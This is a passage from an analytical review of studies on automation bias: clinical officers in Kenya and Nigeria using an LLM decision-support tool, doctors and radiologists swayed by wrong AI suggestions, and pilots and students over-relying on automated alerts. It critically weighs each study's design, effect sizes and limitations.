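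The timing of the check took some trial and error. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because without it officers waited in case an alert was coming.

The tick could encourage errors of omission if officers take it to mean that nothing is wrong. Physicians who later rated Penda's records found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of visits where the signal for treatment was green.

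### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the system between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its two comparison groups add up to 39,579.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as a clinically meaningful error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment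 errors from about 57% to 49%.

The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, two physicians judging whether the same visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement shouldn't favour either group, but relying on notes might favour clinicians with the tool, who wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their notes had a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If an officer examines a child's ears but doesn't write it down, the raters can't tell that the examination happened. Longer notes can't easily explain the whole difference, however, since the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the group with the tool.

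Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models rate the visits, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes until a similar model stopped flagging problems. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and employed several of the authors. Most of the other authors worked for Penda.

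### Getting officers to act on red alerts

At first, officers often did nothing about the alerts. Penda ran the software for the comparison group in what it calls shadow mode, recording the signals without showing them. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one signal still red.

Penda then made the software faster and began a campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers coached individuals and told each officer how often she left alerts red and how she ranked among her peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, so the 13% reduction is best attributed to the software and the campaign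 together.

Like the scores for Burger King's drive-through workers, the ranking rewards people for satisfying the software. One officer complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If the officer was right, ignoring the alert was good care, but it still raised the left-in-red rate. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so the pressure probably did more good than harm. But we can't tell from a falling rate whether officers agreed with the alerts or just obeyed them.

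How much this matters depends on how often the advice is bad. Penda's staff audited 100 cases from the push-button version and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same version, dated July to September 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 of them, about 8%, and in 67 of those the harmful advice went into the final note. At that rate, Penda's audit should have found about eight cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

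### A trial that followed the patients

Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a larger trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. This cluster-randomised trial assigned clinical officers at random to work with or without the tool, and treated each officer's patients as one group. It covered 103 officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o, in a version from May 2025.

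The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

The result reversed once the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. The odds of failure were then 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal is probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 with it and 585 without. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman did worse regardless of who treated them, the raw percentages would make the tool look bad. The confidence interval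 includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The notes did improve when officers used the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, while the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the physicians were again grading what officers wrote, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note does not necessarily mean a better decision. The University of Birmingham treated the result as an improvement in decisions, announcing it under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers found no clear difference in several decisions they could count more directly, such as giving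 antibiotics correctly, starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

| Officer's response to the red alert | Number | Panel thought the response unjustified |
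|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 |

By this measure, under-reliance was a far bigger problem than over-reliance, as it was for caseworkers with a very accurate chatbot. But an officer may have had good reasons she didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test.

### Why better care need not show within 14 days

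Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whether or not the officer makes a mistake. The 2025 study's figures imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits with the tool. If one such error in 100 led to treatment failure within 14 days, a rate chosen only for illustration, the tool would prevent fewer than one failure per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or ten per 1,000, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

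Some mistakes also take longer than two weeks to do harm. A patient with untreated high blood pressure may feel fine for years. Some good decisions, such as refusing antibiotics to someone with a cold, don't make patients feel better. In the 2025 study, 8% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A measure based partly on dissatisfied patients coming back could therefore count against careful prescribing.

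A correct plan also helps only if the patient can buy the medicine and takes it. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a weaker clinic.

The tool could therefore have improved care without a visible effect on patients, or it may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial can't show which, because nobody independent examined the patients at the time of their visits.

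### Doctors who had examined the same patients

Researchers in Nigeria did arrange such examinations. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas and normally did outreach, prevention and basic treatment. At each visit, a worker interviewed the patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The paper doesn't name the model.

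To protect patients, the researchers did not carry out either version of the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient independently, then judged both versions without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. They reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, though reporting one meant writing an explanation.

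The physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the first drafts, and the revisions lowered this by less than one percentage point, a drop that could be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

Laboratory results were similarly mixed. The revised plans included 22 fewer malaria tests for people who didn't have malaria. But they added 13 urine tests and 23 anaemia tests for people without those conditions, and found only one more case of each. They also lost one true case of malaria. The model had correctly advised the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but she removed the test and kept the drugs.

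Abaluck and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5, to sort the feedback into separate recommendations, about 3.8 per patient. Some 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away, while the effect of the rest was unclear. The paper's averages give the rates at which workers followed each kind:

| Recommendation about | Followed when it brought the plan closer | Followed when it took the plan further away |
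|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

If the physician's plan is the standard, the last row gives the two rates that define calibrated trust, *a* and *b*, and they are almost equal. The caseworkers in Los Angeles also adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at much the same rate. The Nigerian workers had some ability to filter the feedback on prescriptions and advice to patients, but almost none on tests. Writing a plan first was not enough to make them good judges of the model's comments.

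The instructions had the model act as an "attending physician", a senior doctor, giving feedback to a community health worker. A sample reply opens with a numbered list headed "Immediate Actions". This might have made workers more willing to obey, but the study didn't compare it with a plainer version.

### The same plans, judged on paper

Doctors from a local university and teaching hospital reviewed the written plans for 59 of the Kano patients. The researchers had chosen these patients because the treating physician thought the first draft was especially harmful or saw a large difference between it and the revision. According to the university doctors, the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients put the reduction at only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

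Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned high blood pressure. The model often urged workers to deal with it, although the model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority. The university doctors thought this advice would do patients a lot of good. They may have been right, since they had more training and perhaps a better grasp of long-term risk. But the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

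Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the Kenyan findings, because doctors in both Penda studies rated diagnosis and treatment by reading notes. But it doesn't show that AI Consult fails to improve care, since the Nigerian workers were writing plans that nobody would use, had no coaching campaign to support them, and received several paragraphs of advice instead of a coloured signal.

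### What first drafts say about skill

The best evidence on skill comes from the first signal of each visit. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues describe this as evidence of "substantial skill gains". Officers said similar things in a survey, and one called the system "a learning tool".

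The finding deserves to be taken seriously because it is based on a comparison group, which most claims about learning from AI lack, and on what officers wrote before they saw any comment on that entry. First drafts of the patient's history improved, and no earlier alert about diagnosis or treatment could have caused that. The improvement in first attempts at treatment is weaker evidence, because an early alert about the history could have led to it.

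The data can't exclude other explanations. The model checks a field whenever the officer clicks out of it, so officers who could see the alerts had a reason to finish typing first, and the others did not. Officers may also have learned what triggers a red alert. For example, Penda instructed the model to flag missing vital signs, and an officer who starts recording every temperature has gained a useful habit but not necessarily any skill in diagnosis. A red alert also doesn't always mean a mistake. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red.

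Most importantly, these officers wrote their first drafts before seeing the AI's advice, but they knew it would check them. An officer might write carefully to avoid a pop-up and become careless again once the pop-ups stop. Measuring how well she works alone would require switching the alerts off for several weeks.

Penda is unusually well placed to run this test, because shadow mode can keep recording the signals after the alerts stop. If first drafts stayed at 35% red, the officers would seem to have learned something lasting. A return to 45% would suggest that the improvement depended on the alerts, and a rise well above the comparison group's rate would be a sign of deskilling. Independent physicians would also need to rate the visits, so that the test didn't depend on the model's ratings alone.

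The other two studies provide less evidence about skill. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, but their trial measured officers only while they worked with or without the tool. The Nigerian study collected an unaided draft for every patient, and each worker saw between 25 and 40 patients, so early drafts could be compared with late ones. The paper does not report that comparison. Even if the drafts had improved, the study had no group without feedback, so it could not show whether the workers had learned from the model or merely got used to the study.

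Penda may already hold some of the missing evidence. If the trial assigned officers to new groups, as its different method of randomisation suggests, about half of its control group had used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks and had just lost access to it. Comparing their notes with those of control officers who had been in the earlier comparison group would give a rough test of what officers retain without the tool. It would also help to interpret the trial, because if the lessons lasted, some control officers were still benefiting from them and the trial would have underestimated AI Consult's benefit to patients.

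## Doctors given wrong AI advice

The health workers in Kenya and Nigeria saw whatever advice the model produced, so the researchers couldn't choose when it would be wrong. Other researchers have planted errors in the advice they gave doctors, or compared cases where doctors saw wrong advice with cases where the advice was wrong but they didn't see it. Doctors have more training than most frontline workers, so they ought to be better at noticing when AI advice is wrong.

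### Radiologists and a simulated system

The clearest older demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. Higher categories broadly mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. A program showed a suggested category for every mammogram. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the program, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

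| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch told the society he was surprised that wrong suggestions affected even this group.

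When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. A hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that its beginners read mammograms as well as its experienced doctors.

The simple model that fitted the Los Angeles caseworkers helps to explain the difference. It assumes that people adopt a fixed share of suggestions, whether right or wrong. That share is the gap between the two columns, 60% for the inexperienced radiologists and 37% for the very experienced ones. The model also implies that, without suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 49% of the time and the very experienced ones 72%. On this model, the very experienced radiologists would have copied fewer suggestions and been more accurate when they relied on their own judgment.

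On the same assumptions, a program that was right 70% of the time would raise the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 49% to about 62% and leave the veterans' almost unchanged. So the people who accept the most wrong suggestions may also gain the most from the program. These figures are rough because they assume the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

### Why planted errors don't measure everyday harm

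The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can sway a radiologist. It can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers decided how many suggestions would be wrong and which ones. A real system might make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as hypotheses for further research.

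Sánchez also describes contrary evidence from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Slightly fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance. The rate should have been higher with AI if it had been causing radiologists to overlook many cancers. They may well have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but its correct advice seems to have more than made up for them.

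These mistakes can still harm the women affected. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, reports on a newer experiment in which the AI sometimes missed a cancer. When it did, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Thinking harder about the AI's suggestion can't correct these errors of omission if the radiologist has barely looked at the part of the image that shows the cancer.

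### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual reference sources. They could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

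Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Under the plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), doctors earn points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. A doctor who adopted a wrong diagnosis could therefore lose points on several of these items.

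Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of an error because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the errors, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

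Training was not enough to prevent over-reliance. It may still have reduced it, but every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the doctors who saw planted errors did worse than they would have alone. The three sound recommendations may have made up for the three bad ones.

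Doctors may not notice that they are deferring. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one of whom said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most said the decision remained theirs, but three recalled a case in which a chatbot's output had risked influencing them strongly. They also pointed out that general practitioners cover a wide range of problems and often have no colleague nearby to ask, which makes a chatbot more useful but its mistakes harder to catch.

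### Suggestions on screen during a consultation

The doctors in Pakistan saw the advice only if they chose to look at it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the consultation and displays suggestions without being asked. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The assistant also used GPT-4o but had no access to the case notes. It displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to do.

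The doctors saw the screen in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. They could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. At least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases (95% interval for the gain 2.7 to 22.6 points). The doctors' first choice was correct in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant may therefore have helped doctors list the right diagnosis more than it helped them rank it first. Consultations with the assistant took 35 seconds longer on average.

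At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The three physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which ones came from consultations with the assistant, and the data are public, so there was little room to bias the scoring. But the design favoured the assistant. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, though a family doctor can normally search for a guideline or ask a colleague. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so the main problem for the doctors using it was probably ignoring good advice.

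Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant during the other 120 consultations but hid its suggestions from the doctors. Its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis agreed with the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't.

Doctors' 55.8% agreement with the wrong suggestions they saw doesn't measure deference alone, because a doctor and a language model can independently make the same mistake when given the same misleading story. If a patient with a blood clot in the lung describes what sounds like a chest infection, both may diagnose an infection. Agreement was 17 points lower when the suggestions were hidden, and this difference estimates the effect of seeing them. The estimate is inconclusive, since its 95% interval runs from a 3-point reduction in agreement to a 37-point increase.

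The raw counts also suggest that these doctors had some ability to filter the advice, though the numbers are small and the pattern may not be real. Agreement with right suggestions was 82% when doctors could see them and 64% when they couldn't. Showing a suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong, but far fewer doctors disagreed with the right suggestions in the first place. About half of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed with a right suggestion seem to have agreed when they saw it, compared with just over a quarter for wrong suggestions.

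### Whether explanations help doctors reject errors

A common proposal is for the AI to explain its reasoning so that doctors can check it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

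Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice give only partial support for this:

| Format | Model's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
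|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges are for cases where the accompanying explanation was itself right or wrong.)

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. They followed them more often when it gave the list of five, so the reasoning looks protective only in that comparison.

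Some of the benefit probably came from the model rather than the radiologists. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step produced one more correct diagnosis out of 20. If this raised radiologists' accuracy on that case from 30% to 90%, for example, their overall score would rise by 3 points, nearly half of the 7.2-point benefit. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than a diagnosis alone when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy with AI in those cases was 90% to 96%, so the model must have got nearly all of them right, which makes them a poor test of whether doctors can reject errors.

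The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a correct AI diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 91% when it was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning, but in that case the reasoning wasn't helping them judge the advice.

The list's poor results are surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. The model's first diagnosis was also wrong more often in this format. Its extra mistakes may have been ones that radiologists would easily have made on their own. The published rates don't separate such mistakes from deference, whereas the hidden suggestions in Madrid made that possible. The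 radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have helped a hospital choose between them.

Other research on AI explanations has mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), says that physicians tend to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt its reasoning as their own. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect.

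A warning about a specific answer may help a doctor more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them a second opinion, unlike an explanation from the model that made the mistake. It would help less if all the models tended to make the same mistakes.

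### Experience, difficult cases and frequent errors

Experience seems to protect doctors best against false alarms. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on a measure of bias towards suggested categories that were too high, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers rated 18 as unremarkable without AI and 14 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 both times. Each group apparently had only three readers, so one unusually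 sceptical person could have made a large difference.

When the AI raises a false alarm, an expert can check the spot it flagged and may recognise a harmless variation in the artery, but a false all-clear leaves her with no particular spot to check. This could explain why the experienced doctors in the mammography experiment still did much worse after wrong suggestions, if many of their mistakes followed suggestions that were too low.

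Years of practice may also matter less than what a doctor learned during them. Most of the experienced doctors in these studies probably learned to read scans without AI. A beginner who sees an AI suggestion with every scan might work for 15 years and not become as resistant to wrong advice. No study described here tests this, because doing so would require following doctors from the start of their training.

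In the Madrid study, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. Wrong suggestions likewise hurt the Los Angeles caseworkers most on questions they could answer alone. The Madrid result has the same weakness as the Los Angeles one, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how well doctors did without the assistant. With only about three unassisted attempts per case, luck would produce some of this pattern even if the assistant helped equally with every case. The finding that weaker doctors gained more has the same problem, though each doctor's score rests on more consultations.

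Wrong advice was common in all four of the main experiments:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 30% after the first ten | Planted | Right suggestions on other mammograms |
| Written cases in Pakistan | 50% in one group | Mostly planted | Unaltered advice on the same cases |
| Voice consultations in Madrid | 38% | The model's own | The same assistant with its suggestions hidden |
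| Explanations for US radiologists | 20–35% | The model's own | Other formats, and no AI |

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the total harm, but doctors might also check the advice less, as ASHABot's users did. The four experiments can't show how much either effect matters, because none varied the error rate while keeping the cases and the adviser the same. Comparing the experiments doesn't help much, because the doctors, tasks and scoring also differed.

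The experiments also provide little evidence about personas, because none of them varied the adviser's name or manner. The closest evidence comes from earlier work by Gaube et al., which *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a radiologist. The content of the advice may therefore matter more to doctors than who appears to give it, although a label is a much weaker cue than a voice or a friendly manner.

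### Specialists' notes that showed no sign of copying

A trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China found no sign that doctors were adopting a chatbot's conclusions wholesale (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). About two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. When patients had used PreA on their own, consultations lasted just over three minutes instead of nearly four and a half, a 29% reduction.

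One might expect a busy doctor to copy from PreA in these conditions, so Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used it from those of patients who had not. The classifier did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment that the specialists recorded. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in about two-thirds of the cases reviewed, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. As in Madrid, this agreement doesn't prove that the doctors deferred to the AI.

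Tao and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. The trial had no planted errors, and a specialist who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same thing as one who works it out, so only copied mistakes would stand out, and there may have been few of them. As a made-up example, if PreA was wrong about 5% of its roughly 1,400 patients and specialists copied half of those errors, about 35 notes would contain a copied mistake. A comparison of all the notes could easily miss them. The specialists also reported some influence, with 72 of the 111 saying PreA was useful in their decisions and 63 of those 72 naming its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature.

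The trial makes it unlikely that the reports changed specialists' decisions on a large scale, and it involved doctors treating real patients, unlike the four main experiments. A stronger test would have the chatbot interview every patient but give its report to only half of the specialists. Independent doctors could then identify the wrong reports, and the researchers could compare how often each half of the specialists made the same mistakes as those reports.

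## Airline pilots: false prompts and the loss of hand-flying skill

Airline pilots can catch a mistaken computer more easily than the doctors who saw wrong AI advice, because the cockpit usually contains other instruments that contradict it. The doctors often had to judge the advice against an ambiguous scan or a patient's story. In the 1990s, psychologists tested whether pilots check those other instruments. Later researchers tested what experienced pilots can still do with the computers switched off. Nobody appears to have run a similar test with nurses or caseworkers who use chatbots.

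### An engine fire that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which electronic screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared for the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would help to confirm a real engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system, which monitors the engines and shows warnings on a screen, falsely reported an engine fire.

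Almost all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots could have checked the other indicators in a few seconds. A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine on weak evidence of a fire, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy the aircraft, but these pilots rejected that reasoning when they had time to think about it.

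Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Kim's volunteers similarly overstated how often they had used the AI's sources. An employer who asks a worker what she checked before a mistake may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Almost everyone obeyed the false fire message, even though it had no name, voice or friendly manner. Aviation Today suggests that people treat computers as authority figures and assume that computers are cleverer than their users. People evidently defer to computers that have no persona, though a persona may add to this effect.

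All the pilots in the experiment had the alerting system, so the results can't show how they would have done without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. It doesn't give the number of crews, and such round percentages could come from very few crews.

### Students with and without an imperfect aid

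In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a larger comparison, with 80 students. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft's symbol passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

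The students faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of them, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The report doesn't state the averages for events with wrong instructions, but they can be calculated from its other results.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
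|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without it, although both groups had the same gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

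Even so, the aid helped overall. On average, each correct instruction added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each failure took away about 0.52. If students had behaved the same way however reliable the aid was, one that was right 80% of the time would have neither helped nor hurt them overall. That threshold is close to the 84% of events that students got right working alone, just as the threshold for the caseworkers in Los Angeles was close to their unaided accuracy. But this calculation counts every event equally, and in a real cockpit, responding faster to ten routine prompts may not make up for missing one serious fault.

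These students over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it. The aid caught 94% of events, but the students thought it caught about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. If an employer found the same pattern among staff, telling them that the system was less reliable than they thought would help little.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's summary reverses this finding, stating that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The strongest correlation (0.66) was between following wrong instructions and agreeing that the aid let students "off-load responsibility". The students answered these questions after the trials, so some may have been rationalising what they had done.

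The aid in this experiment didn't free attention for other work, a benefit people sometimes cite in defense of automation and one that Bainbridge's example of pilots planning more on autopilot suggests. Students who had the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult.

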